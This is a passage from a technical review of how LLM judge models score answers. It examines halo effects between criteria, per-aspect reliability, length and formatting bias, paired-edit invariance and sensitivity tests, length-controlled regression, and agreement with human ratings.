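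Without the baselines, clarity scores are bunched between 4.79 and 4.99, with almost no room left at the top of the scale. Both GPT-4 versions have 4.99, so the scale couldn't show whether one wrote more clearly than the other. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found the same bunching in other judges' overall ratings, along with frequent ties.

A ceiling often weakens correlations, because most of the remaining differences are noise. Here clarity still correlates at 0.97 with helpfulness, probably because each system's figure is an average over 800 answers, which cancels most of the noise. The effect can be severe with single answers. In *Beyond correlation* (2024), the median human score for being engaging was 3, the top of the scale, for over 96% of a set of chat replies. On another criterion the human median was 3 for every reply. A judge matched it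 about 80% of the time, yet the chance-corrected agreement was -0.07, slightly worse than chance, because the human medians did not vary.

The averages also don't show how scores are related within each system. If better models write answers that are both clearer and more often true, the averages for clarity and factuality will rise together across models, even when clear answers from any one model are no more likely to be true than confusing ones. The 0.97 for helpfulness and factuality therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 was unable to tell the two apart in a single answer. It did separate clarity from factuality when it scored the false answer about Facebook's name. The 0.11 for engagement shows that the engagement score wasn't just a copy of the helpfulness score, but it doesn't show that the score measured engagement. Settling either question would take the 800 individual scores for each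 system.

### Five criteria and one verdict on Arena-Hard

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult requests from Chatbot Arena. Four judge models compared each answer with one from a reference model on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The prompt included an instruction not to mix the criteria. Each judge then considered how much weight each criterion deserved for that request and gave an overall verdict, from "much worse" to "much better".

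In one of the main settings, the rank correlations between criteria, averaged over the four judges, were above 0.93 for most pairs. This is surprisingly high for criteria such as completeness and conciseness, which often conflict. Feuer and colleagues also had the judges score one criterion at a time. The scores changed a great deal but the ranking of the models stayed much the same, so they concluded that scoring the criteria together had not caused the high correlations. Stable rankings are only indirect evidence for this, because model rankings could be similar across criteria whether or not the judges distinguish the criteria in individual answers.

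Feuer and colleagues then asked whether the criterion scores explain the overall verdict. They fitted this regression, where oᵢ is the verdict on answer i, f₁ᵢ to f₅ᵢ are its five criterion scores, and eᵢ is whatever the scores leave over:

oᵢ = b₀ + b₁f₁ᵢ + b₂f₂ᵢ + b₃f₃ᵢ + b₄f₄ᵢ + b₅f₅ᵢ + eᵢ

The weights b₁ to b₅ are the ones that predict the judge's verdicts best. The explained share of the variance is

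R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the mean verdict)

If the squared differences from the mean add up to 200 and the squared errors to 50, R² is 0.75 and 25% of the variance remains unexplained. A second version of the model added squares and products of the scores, in case the judges combined them in a more complicated way. This raised R² by less than 0.04 for every judge. These are the shares that the better of the two models left unexplained.

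| Judge | Variance in verdicts left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–91% |

A halo effect alone doesn't explain both results. If one general impression drove all five criterion scores and the verdict, the scores would predict the verdict very well, so something else must be weakening that relationship. One possible cause is the prompt's instruction to weight the criteria differently for different requests, since the regression uses one set of weights for all of them. The regression would therefore leave part of the verdict unexplained if the judge sensibly gave more weight to correctness in a medical question and to style in a poem.

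Faulty output may also contribute. DeepSeek-R1-32B failed to give readable scores in about 8% to 40% of cases, depending on the setting, and the software then recorded "no preference". GPT-3.5-Turbo failed to give readable safety scores in 33% of cases in one setting. The 90% figure is therefore a poor guide to how a judge that reliably gives readable scores reaches its verdicts. Even the 26% figure for GPT-4o-mini shows that its criterion scores do not fully explain its verdict.

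More recent results are mixed. In *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026), three language models gave university students' work separate scores for coverage and accuracy, for justification and reasoning, and for terminology and clarity. Correlations between the scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.99. For one model, Qwen, the other two scores predicted about 98% of the variance in the coverage score, so the coverage score added almost no information. For all three models, the terminology and clarity score was the most distinct.

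*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found the opposite with news summaries. Its two judges separated four criteria about as sharply as expert raters did, and far more sharply than crowd workers. The comparison used Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that also falls when one criterion gets higher marks than another. A judge that always scored fluency a point above coherence would appear to separate them even if the two scores rose and fell together. The result is still good evidence that judges don't always merge their criteria.

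### Halo or all-round quality

Scores for different aspects can correlate highly even when a judge measures them separately, because good answers tend to be good in many ways. A model that understands a question is more likely to answer it correctly, cover the right points and explain them in a sensible order. People's ratings show the same overlap. Using a statistical model of data on people's preferences, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) estimated a correlation of 1.006 between task effectiveness and reasoning. A true correlation can't exceed 1, so the estimate means that the two were indistinguishable in the data.

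To detect halo, a researcher has to remove the correlation between scores that comes from real differences in quality. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) did this with 12 judge models and 977 essays written for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the main data. Each judge scored every essay three times on five competencies. A judge's raw scores for different competencies correlated at 0.48 to 0.79, while the existing human scores correlated at 0.64.

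Sunkavalli then fitted a model that predicts each score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of the competency. The residual is the actual score minus the prediction. If the model predicts 120 points on each competency and a judge gives 160 on all five, every residual is +40, and the judge seems to be overrating the essay as a whole. If the judge gives 160 for grammar and 80 for argument, the residuals are +40 and -40, which looks more like the judge scored the two separately. The average correlation between residuals, called residual halo, was 0.264 across the 12 judges and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Most of the raw correlation therefore reflected real differences in quality, but some judges' scores still showed a substantial effect of general impression.

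This method could miss an impression that all the judges share. If every judge favors long essays, the model will tend to include that preference in "overall quality" instead of leaving it in the residuals.

Whether judges showed more halo than people depended on how Sunkavalli compared them. He first compared the judges with trained raters who had scored different essays, in English. Those raters showed residual halo of 0.00 to 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on another, so the judges' halo seemed to match or exceed the human level. When he had the judges score the same English essays on the same traits and analysed all the scores in one statistical model, the judges showed less halo than the raters.

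| | Two trained raters | Judges, range | Judges, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay set 7 | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Essay set 8 | 0.53 and 0.59 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 |

No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two raters on either set. The raters' residual halo rose from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59 when a different model was used to analyse the same scores, so residual halo from one study can't serve as a benchmark for another. Sunkavalli regards it as an open question whether judge models show more halo than trained people, partly because he planned the second comparison only after seeing the first result. For now there is no credible evidence that they do when both score the same essays.

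He also tested the usual remedy, which is to score each competency in a separate call. Six of the cheaper judges scored 125 essays again this way. Median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and it fell for five of the six. That is a large improvement, though it takes five calls instead of one. The test also shows more than Feuer and colleagues could from rankings, because it measures the overlap between aspects directly.

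### Reliability aspect by aspect

The same judge can be much more reliable on some aspects than on others. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured reliability for seven judges using the criteria from G-Eval and HelpSteer2. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it estimates a student's ability and the properties of each exam question together. In this study, the answers being judged replace the students, and four versions of the judge's prompt replace the questions. One version is the original, and the others contain typing errors, extra line breaks or a few synonyms. The method estimates each answer's underlying quality and how sharply each prompt distinguishes good answers from bad ones.

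Choi and colleagues report reliability, the share of variation in estimated quality that isn't estimation error, and treat 0.70 as the minimum. The table gives the lowest and highest reliability among the seven judges. The TopicalChat criteria apply to replies in conversations, and the HelpSteer2 criteria to answers from assistants.

| Criterion | Reliability across seven judges |
|---|---|
| Engagingness (TopicalChat) | 0.70–0.87 |
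| Naturalness (TopicalChat) | 0.57–0.87 |
| Understandability (TopicalChat) | 0.34–0.53 |
| Helpfulness (HelpSteer2) | 0.64–0.86 |
| Correctness (HelpSteer2) | 0.54–0.76 |
| Coherence (HelpSteer2) | 0.40–0.68 |
| Verbosity (HelpSteer2) | 0.74–0.87 |

Engagingness has a higher figure than one might expect for such a subjective quality, while understandability and coherence, the two criteria closest to clarity, have the lowest. Choi and colleagues take a figure below 0.70 as a sign that the model isn't capable of judging, but Zhu objects that the figure also depends on how much the replies differ. If nearly every reply is understandable, even an excellent judge will get a low figure for understandability. That criterion also allowed only two scores, which left little room for variation. The low clarity figures may therefore reflect easy material and a coarse scale as much as poor judging.

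Low reliability can make two aspects look more distinct than they are. If the reliability is 0.80 for engagement and 0.43 for clarity, an observed correlation of 0.50 between them becomes 0.85 after correcting for unreliability.

The judges' scoring could also shift when the prompt changed slightly. On a measure of this instability, where Choi and colleagues consider 0.10 or less acceptable, GPT-4o's figure for engagingness was 0.52. More detailed instructions reduced it to 0.16, and asking the judge to reason first reduced it to 0.06. The same request for reasoning raised GPT-4o-mini's figure from 0.17 to 0.39. Replacing the three-point scale for engagingness with a five-point one raised reliability to between 0.91 and 0.94 for all seven judges, which suggests the scale was part of the problem.

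Choi and colleagues analysed each criterion on its own, so their results don't show that engagingness is separate from the other criteria. On the text tasks, the judges' scores correlated with human scores at only about 0.2 to 0.5.

Judges and people may also find different aspects hard to score. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 fairly small open models rate 1,600 news summaries that people had already rated. They measured how far the ratings of each case differed from a statistical model's predictions. They counted a case as hard for judges or for people if this difference was above that group's median, so about half of all cases were hard for each group. Consistency with the source article was hard in 75% of cases for the judges and 51% for people. Coherence was hard in 35% of cases for the judges and 57% for people. A developer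 who knows that a judge scores coherence well therefore still knows little about how well it scores consistency with the source.

### When to report several scores and when to report one

The decision depends on how the judge's scores relate to each other and to people's ratings.

| Result of the checks | What to report |
|---|---|
| Each score agrees best with people's ratings of the same aspect, and the corrected correlations are clearly below 1 | Separate scores |
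| Two aspects are almost identical for both the judge and people | One score for the pair |
| People distinguish two aspects but the judge doesn't | One overall score from the judge, and human ratings for any aspect that matters |
| Nearly every answer gets the same score, or reliability is low | No score for that aspect until a finer scale or more varied answers have fixed the problem |

Whether the aspects need to be measured separately also depends on how the scores are used. For *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open model, the developers had a judge rate answers to 60,829 prompts on four aspects. The aspects were strongly correlated, so in a later stage of training they had the judge score only helpfulness. That is reasonable for picking the best of several answers, since using four nearly identical scores would mostly lead to the same choice and take more computation.

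Passing over truthfulness, as the developers did, would be riskier in a report on how well the model serves people. They did so partly because it had the weakest correlation with the other three aspects, although in their tests it was slightly better than helpfulness, on average, at identifying the preferred answer. For a reader who wants to know what a model gets wrong, the aspect least like the others is the most worth keeping. Even when helpfulness and factuality are very highly correlated, a few answers can seem helpful but be false, and a developer would want to see those separately.

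## Checking that scores respond to substance rather than length or polish

A judge model can give clearly separate scores for clarity, depth and engagement and still base all three on surface features. It might give higher clarity scores to answers with bullet points, higher depth scores to long answers and higher engagement scores to answers that open with "Great question!" A developer who trained a model to raise these scores would add length, bullet points and flattery to its answers without making them more useful.

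Changing one thing about an answer and having the judge score both versions is more informative than comparing scores with answer length. Comparing scores with length is a natural first check, but it can't show whether the judge is rewarding length itself, because a good answer often needs more words than a poor one.

### Two tests with edited answers

In an invariance test, the developer adds padding, turns a paragraph into a list or makes the tone warmer while keeping the content the same, and the score should not change. A construct sensitivity test checks whether the score changes, as it should, when the developer alters something substantive, such as a fact, a condition or a hedge like "may", and keeps the style and length almost the same.

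Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, express the results as two rates:

Invariance (S) = neutral edits that leave the verdict the same / all neutral edits

Sensitivity (R) = meaningful edits that change the verdict / all meaningful edits

Neither rate is informative without the other. A judge that gives every answer a 4 has perfect invariance and zero sensitivity, while one that changes its score after every edit has the reverse. Both would average 0.5 across the two rates, so a single combined figure can't distinguish them. Most research on the biases of judge models has tested only invariance, and the judge that always gives a 4 would pass all of those tests.

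To apply the invariance test to the earlier advice about brushing a cut apple with lemon juice, a developer could add "Many people wonder about this when they prepare fruit in advance", which shouldn't raise the helpfulness score. For the sensitivity test, the developer could change the advice to say that the acid speeds up browning instead of slowing it. The answer would read just as well, but its factuality score should fall.

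Suppose the developer makes both kinds of edit to 100 answers. Padding leaves 88 helpfulness scores unchanged, raises 10 and lowers 2, so invariance is 0.88 and the judge seems to mildly prefer padding. The changed facts lower the factuality score in 64 cases, so sensitivity is 0.64. The developer should also rescore the original answers. If 12 of the 100 helpfulness scores change without any edit, the invariance of 0.88 mostly reflects random variation, and only the excess of increases over decreases suggests length bias.

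### Which edits are neutral

Whether an edit is neutral depends on the aspect being scored. Tone, for example, matters for engagement but not for factuality. The table applies just-eval's definitions to a few examples.

| Edit | Factuality | Clarity | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a friendly greeting | Same | Same | May rise |
| Put six steps from one paragraph into a numbered list | Same | May rise | Same |
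| Add empty sentences | Same | May fall | May fall |
| Replace a correct date with a wrong one | Should fall | Same | Same |
| Put the explanation in a confusing order | Same | Should fall | May fall |

The size of an edit doesn't show whether it changes the meaning, since a complete rewrite can preserve a claim that adding a single "not" would reverse.

People should confirm that each edit does what the developer intended, because otherwise one model's mistakes become the standard for judging another. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) describes a reasonable way to do this. Six computer science graduate students compared original answers with 250 padded versions and 250 versions whose emotional tone had been changed. Three of them rated each pair from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better) on four dimensions, including whether the edit had preserved every factual claim.

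This check matters most for padding, which is hard to write without changing the claim. Chen and colleagues had a model pad scientific sentences, and it used phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something the evidence didn't show. In a first batch of 46 edits, most annotators thought about two thirds had changed how much the sentence claimed. A filter for such phrases reduced this to 10.9%, but the annotators still disagreed about whether describing something more precisely changes the claim. Chen and colleagues had decided in advance to drop any type of edit on which agreement was below 0.75, so they excluded both of their length edits, and their invariance figure doesn't cover length.

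### Why estimates of length bias differ

Three studies from 2026 measured different things and reached very different conclusions about length. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) audited 21 judge models from nine providers, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found almost no verbosity bias. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges from 2024 and 2025 and found that some preferred longer answers, while others were neutral or slightly preferred shorter ones. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that padding affected weak judges far more than strong ones.

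| Study | Test items | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues | 2,391 pairs of ordinary answers from MT-Bench | Correlation between the difference in length and the judge's choice | Below 0.011 for all 21 judges |
| Soumik | 50 pairs of a short answer and an expanded version | Share of choices for the longer answer minus share for the shorter | +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, -0.04 for GPT-4o, -0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4 |
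| Yang and colleagues | LLMBar, 419 pairs in which the worse answer has superficial appeal | Effect on verdicts of adding one fixed, harmless string of padding | 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, about 0.13 for the MiniMax models |

The audit's measure can't separate length from quality. An unbiased judge's scores will correlate positively with length if the longer answers in a dataset are usually better, while a judge that gives padded answers higher scores could show no correlation if the longer answers are usually worse.

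The audit's correlations are also suspiciously small. With 2,391 comparisons, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.02, positive or negative, yet the largest of the 21 values is 0.0103. The judges saw every pair in both orders, so one possible explanation is that the two orders cancelled out. This would happen if the analysis reversed the verdicts for the second order but not the lengths. Norman and colleagues warn that their result comes from one prompt and one measure and doesn't show that verbosity bias is solved. The audit is weak evidence that padding has no effect.

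Soumik's test is closer to a paired edit. The short answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178, and the expansions were meant to add elaboration without new facts. But in 16 of the 50 pairs the expanded answer was shorter than the original, so the longer answer was the original. Claude's score of -0.12 is a net difference of only six pairs, which could easily be chance. When the prompt asked for criterion scores and step-by-step reasoning, Claude's score rose to +0.14 and GPT-4o's to +0.28. There is fairly good evidence that some judges prefer longer answers, but not that any judge family prefers shorter ones.

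In the study by Yang and colleagues, the weakest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, performed so poorly that its result may not reflect the effect of length. It chose the better answer in only 46.3% of LLMBar pairs, slightly below chance, and changed its verdict in 32% of cases when the two answers swapped places. A judge that is close to guessing will often change its verdict after any edit. The MiniMax models were much more stable. Swapping the answers changed 12% to 15% of their verdicts, and padding had about as large an effect.

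A fourth definition handles quality better than a plain correlation. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), which is about judges that also look at images, splits the test pairs into those where the better answer is longer and those where it is shorter:

Length bias = accuracy when the better answer is longer − accuracy when the better answer is shorter

A judge that always picks the longer answer scores 1, and a judge that is always right scores 0, even if most of the better answers are long. The measure works on ordinary, unedited answers, but it depends on human verdicts that do not favor length.

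These results most plausibly mean that padding affects good recent judges much less than weak ones, but still affects them. The results don't support a single figure for "length bias" that a developer could apply to a new judge, prompt and task.

### The rest of the 21-judge audit

Norman and colleagues also measured how well the judges agreed with existing labels. On MT-Bench, judges agreed with human experts on 79% to 85% of the pairs where the expert had a preference, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51. Ties probably explain much of this gap of 34 to 41 points, which Norman and colleagues attribute to chance agreement. The percentages leave out pairs that the expert called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. If judges and experts would agree a third of the time by chance, as the audit assumes, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to raw agreement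 of about 65%. Soumik counted ties and found similar agreement, 58% to 66%, for five judges with a simple prompt.

Judges' rankings also changed a great deal from one test to another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, where the labels reflect objective correctness. Kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench and from 0.62 to 0.90 on RewardBench, which pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one. A developer who picks a judge because it matches people's preferences may therefore get one that is poor at recognising correct answers.

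A judge can give consistent results over repeated runs and still be biased by the order of the answers. Qwen 3 8B had the highest reliability of the judges tested on MT-Bench, 0.992 over repeated runs, but it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time when the split should have been even. Norman and colleagues therefore recommend showing every pair in both orders. They also recommend testing judges on at least one set of preferences and one set of correct answers.

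### Controlling for length with a regression

Paired edits show whether a judge has a length bias, but they don't correct scores that it has already given. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a widely used correction. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, the method fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the model's answer and the reference answer. In simplified form:

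ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + c × d

Here p is the probability that the model's answer wins, a stands for the effects of the model and the instruction, d is the standardised length difference and c is the length coefficient. The left-hand side is the log-odds. Setting d to zero gives the predicted win rate for answers of equal length.

Suppose a model wins 62% of its comparisons, the length coefficient is 0.4, and the model's answers are on average one standard deviation longer than the reference answers.

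1. The log-odds of a 62% win rate are ln(0.62 / 0.38) = 0.49.
2. The length difference contributes 0.4 × 1 = 0.40.
3. Without it, the log-odds are 0.49 − 0.40 = 0.09.
4. This corresponds to a win rate of 1 / (1 + e^−0.09) = 0.52.

At equal length, the model would be expected to win about 52% of the time, so most of its apparent lead was associated with length. The real method makes a prediction for each instruction and averages the predictions, which can give a slightly different result.

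According to *RainbowPO*, this length correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval's leaderboard and Chatbot Arena's from 0.93 to 0.98. That suggests the judge rewarded length more than Arena voters did, though the voters may also have been biased toward length.

The correction can also go wrong when a model's answers vary too little in length. If a model always writes 400 words and the reference answers are about 150, the data contain no evidence of how the judge would score 150-word answers from that model, so the regression has to extrapolate. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this, and suggests prompting the model for shorter or longer answers to get more variation.

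A more basic objection is that useful detail makes answers longer. If someone asks how to contest a parking fine, one answer might explain the form, while a longer one also gives the deadline and lists the evidence to attach. A judge could prefer the longer answer purely because of the deadline. If longer answers in a large dataset often contain more useful detail, the regression will attribute some of that detail's value to length and subtract it, so a model that is better because it is more thorough could lose its lead.

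Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) partly addressed this in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* by adding content to the regression. They used 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions and estimated how much of each answer's content was missing from the other. For human experts, a one-standard-deviation increase in the length difference lowered the probability of choosing the longer answer by 1.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. A one-standard-deviation increase in distinct content raised it by 4.2 points. Two of the four judge models, Gemma and Qwen, strongly preferred longer answers even after this adjustment, while Skywork, a model trained specifically to judge answers, had almost no such preference. The content measure captures how different an answer is, but not whether the extra material is true or useful.

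Paired edits address the objection more directly because the developer decides what the extra words contain. One version of the parking answer could add the deadline and another the same number of empty words. A good judge would reward the deadline and ignore the padding. Soumik ran a rough version of this comparison. Besides the expansions, he cut 25 full answers from an average of 485 words to about 182. With the simple prompt, all five judges preferred the full version in 88% to 100% of cases. They included GPT-4o, which had been almost neutral about padding, so a judge can prefer complete answers without preferring filler. This was an easy test, however, because the cuts removed most of the answer, and it doesn't show that a judge would notice one missing deadline.

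Telling the judge to ignore length may have very little effect. When Hou and colleagues added such an instruction to their prompt, each of the four judges changed no more than 3% of its verdicts.

### Formatting, tone and confident wording

Formatting seems to affect many judges more than length does. Soumik had a model write 50 answers both in plain prose and in markdown, a syntax for headings, bold text and lists. The judges saw each pair in both orders. On the same scale as for length, the preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o was again the exception, at only +0.10. Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict reduced the preference to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.49 for Claude.

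Markdown may make an answer better, so Soumik compared the judges with two people, himself and a volunteer, on 30 of the pairs. The two people chose markdown 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. This is weak evidence about readers in general, because there were only two people and they agreed with each other on just 53% of pairs. Claude's preference for markdown also varied by topic, from +1.00 in mathematics and factual questions to zero in creative writing. That could partly reflect good judgment, since a list is more useful for a calculation than for a story.

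Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested 18 judges on a wider range of surface features. They started with pairs of answers in which people had preferred one. A model then rewrote both answers, adding a feature such as length or confident wording to the worse answer and removing it from the better one. The table shows, for six of the judges, how often the rewriting turned a correct verdict into a wrong one.

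| Judge | Length | Attractive formatting | Confident wording | Emotional tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 35.3% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 22.4% | 17.7% | 10.6% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% | 11.6% | 6.7% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 13.0% | 12.2% | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 5.9% | 5.5% |

Some of these changes are random. Across all 12 kinds of bias in the study, including flattery and answer order, 384 of Claude's correct verdicts became wrong, but 291 of its wrong verdicts became correct. Its net loss of accuracy was only about 2 percentage points, compared with about 22 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The check on the edits is another weakness, because Zhou and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, not people, to confirm that the originally preferred answer was still better. They kept only 291 of 500 length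 pairs, and the discarded pairs may include some where length biased Gemini's verdict.

Leaderboards can correct for formatting in the same way as for length. Chatbot Arena's style control adds answer length and the number of headings, lists and bold passages to the regression, then estimates how models would rank if their answers were equal in length and formatting. But Arena's votes come from people, so the correction removes a preference that voters expressed. It makes sense for a developer who wants to know which model gives better information, but less so for one who wants to know which model people would rather read, because a clear layout is part of what they chose.

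### URIAL's examples and just-eval's definitions

The same question arises with URIAL, which scored so well on just-eval in 2023. Lin and colleagues deliberately gave its example answers friendly openings, numbered points and closing summaries. They had noticed that people often disliked the answers a base model gave after seeing plain examples, even when they had no factual errors.

This style closely matches the scoring instructions. The numbered points give the structure that just-eval counts as clarity, the details under each point add depth, and the friendly opening and summary give the human-like tone that counts as engagement. URIAL may therefore show a base model how to produce the features that the judge is told to score, and scoring several aspects separately doesn't prevent this.

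Results for the same base model, Llama-2-7b, show what restyled examples were associated with.

| Examples in the prompt | Helpfulness | Clarity | Factuality | Depth | Engagement | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, the same for every question | 3.32 | 4.33 | 3.56 | 2.67 | 3.23 | 87 |
| Plain, chosen to resemble the question | 3.98 | 4.52 | 4.00 | 3.62 | 4.02 | 157 |
| URIAL, restyled, with general instructions | 4.22 | 4.81 | 4.16 | 3.88 | 4.65 | 200 |

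URIAL scored 0.63 points higher than the better of the two plain set-ups for engagement, but only 0.16 higher for factuality. We would expect roughly this if restyling mostly changed the style and the judge could tell style from accuracy. The comparison with the weaker set-up is less reassuring, because factuality rose by 0.60 even though the model's stored knowledge was the same. Better prompting may have drawn out more correct answers, or the judge may have mistaken polish for accuracy.

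Length alone can't explain URIAL's high scores. With Llama-2-70b, its answers scored higher than the tuned model's on all five aspects, although they were about a third shorter. Among the 13 stronger systems in the results, the correlation between average length and average depth score is below 0.2. To test the effect of style, a developer could remove the greeting, list formatting and closing summary from URIAL's answers, have people confirm that no useful content was lost, and have the judge score the answers again. A fall in engagement would be reasonable, but a fall in factuality would show that the judge had been rewarding presentation.

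### How often judges notice a change in meaning

Chen and colleagues ran the sensitivity test on seven judges and items from four domains. They chose whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence as the quality to test, because it allows very small edits. Some edits widened the scope of a claim, for example by changing "some" to "all". Others made the claim stronger without changing what it covered, for example by removing "may". For the invariance test, they changed the format, the level of formality or the order of clauses.

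One family of models wrote the edits, a second checked them and a third judged them. Three human annotators then labelled whether each of the 478 edits changed how much the sentence claimed, without knowing which sentence was the original. Pairs of annotators agreed 85% of the time on average. The annotators confirmed 246 of the 288 edits meant to change the claim, and the study kept only those, along with 96 of the 190 edits meant to be neutral.

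The judges gave graded scores, and the researchers chose a cut-off for each judge that kept invariance, the share of neutral edits that left the verdict unchanged, at 0.90 or above. Invariance averaged 0.945, but sensitivity averaged 0.319, which means the judges also left their verdict unchanged after about two thirds of the edits that people agreed had made a claim go further.

| Edit | Should the verdict change? | How often it changed |
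|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | Yes | 44.5% |
| Extend the claim to another field or setting | Yes | 44.5% |
| Remove a condition | Yes | 37.9% |
| Present one observation as a general fact | Yes | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | Yes | 29.9% |
| Add an intensifier | Yes | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge | Yes | 21.0% |
| Reorder clauses | No | 8.4% |
| Change the level of formality | No | 5.3% |
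| Change the format | No | 2.9% |

Edits to scope changed the verdict 38.3% of the time on average, and edits to strength 26.2%. All seven judges changed their verdicts more often for scope edits, though for Llama 4 Scout the difference was close to zero. Removing a hedge had the least effect of all the meaningful edits. In advice, "this may help" and "this helps" can lead to different decisions, and a judge that overlooks the difference won't discourage overconfident answers.

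The judges did respond to meaning, since meaningful edits changed their verdicts nearly six times as often as neutral ones. Their low sensitivity is partly due to the method, which counted a score that moved slightly without crossing the cut-off as no change. A different cut-off would have caught more meaningful edits but also produced more changes after neutral ones. Most of the judges were small or inexpensive models, and the best, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a sensitivity of 0.561, compared with 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout, so a larger current model might do considerably better.

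Chen and colleagues then asked whether existing test sets would reveal this weakness. They trained simple predictors to reproduce the labels in five public datasets from surface features such as length, punctuation, formatting and character patterns. Four of these datasets contain pairs of answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Dataset | Labels reproduced from surface features |
|---|---|
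| MT-Bench, human votes | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |

A judge could therefore agree with people on two thirds of MT-Bench pairs without assessing what the answers say. People may have preferred certain surface features, or better answers may also have tended to look different, and Chen and colleagues can't tell which. Either way, the result makes the near-zero length correlations in the 21-judge audit harder to accept. Those judges agreed with most of the human votes, so their scores would probably show some link with length, although the predictors also used features other than length.

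Trying to remove length as a cue from a test set can also create a new shortcut. RewardBench was designed to keep better answers from being longer than worse ones, but in the released set, always choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. A judge that prefers shorter answers would therefore do better than chance. RM-Bench comes closest to 50% because it includes every answer in three styles. Test set developers could copy this design so that the better answer is sometimes short and plain, and sometimes long and polished.

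The sensitivity results come from judging whether scientific claims overreach, and they may not carry over to helpfulness or clarity. A judge might be better or worse at noticing a missing step in a recipe than a missing "may" in a research summary. To test clarity scores, the edits could put steps in the wrong order or leave a technical term unexplained. Helpfulness is harder to test because whether a change matters depends on the person asking. Removing the oven temperature from a recipe ruins it for a beginner but may make no difference to an experienced baker, so the people who confirm the edits would need to know who asked the question and why.

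## Comparing scores with human preferences

A judge model that detects changed facts and ignores padding can still rank answers differently from the people who read them. It might give more weight to completeness than they do, or penalize a cold tone less. To find out, a developer has to have people and the judge assess the same answers.

### Collecting the human ratings

A sound comparison takes five steps.

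1. Sample prompts that real users have sent, including the less common kinds. Public test sets are a poorer choice, because the judge may have seen them in training.
2. Have at least three people rate each answer on each aspect, without seeing one another's ratings or the judge's. Ask them separately which of two answers is better overall.
3. Give the people and the judge the same definitions, and vary the order of the answers.
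4. Let both say that two answers are equally good, and keep those ties in the data.
5. Divide the prompts into two sets at the start. Use one set to improve the judge's instructions, and keep the other as a test set for the final figures.

A developer who tries twenty versions of the judge's prompt and keeps the one that agrees best with people has partly chosen the version that happened to suit those answers, so agreement will probably fall on new ones. Measuring agreement on a separate test set avoids counting this luck.

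Agreement between a judge model and people can depend heavily on whether ties are included. Suppose people call 40 of 100 pairs equal, and the judge, which always picks a winner, picks the response people preferred in 48 of the other 60. Agreement is 80% without the ties and 48% with them. Only the lower figure reflects the 40 pairs in which the judge picked a winner and people didn't.

### Reading the agreement figures

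Raw agreement is the share of items on which the judge and people give the same verdict. It can be high by chance if both usually favor the same option. Suppose the judge and a human rater agree on 80% of pairs, and each chooses option A 70% of the time. If they chose at random at that rate, both would pick A in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases and both would pick B in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so they would agree 58% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

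κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

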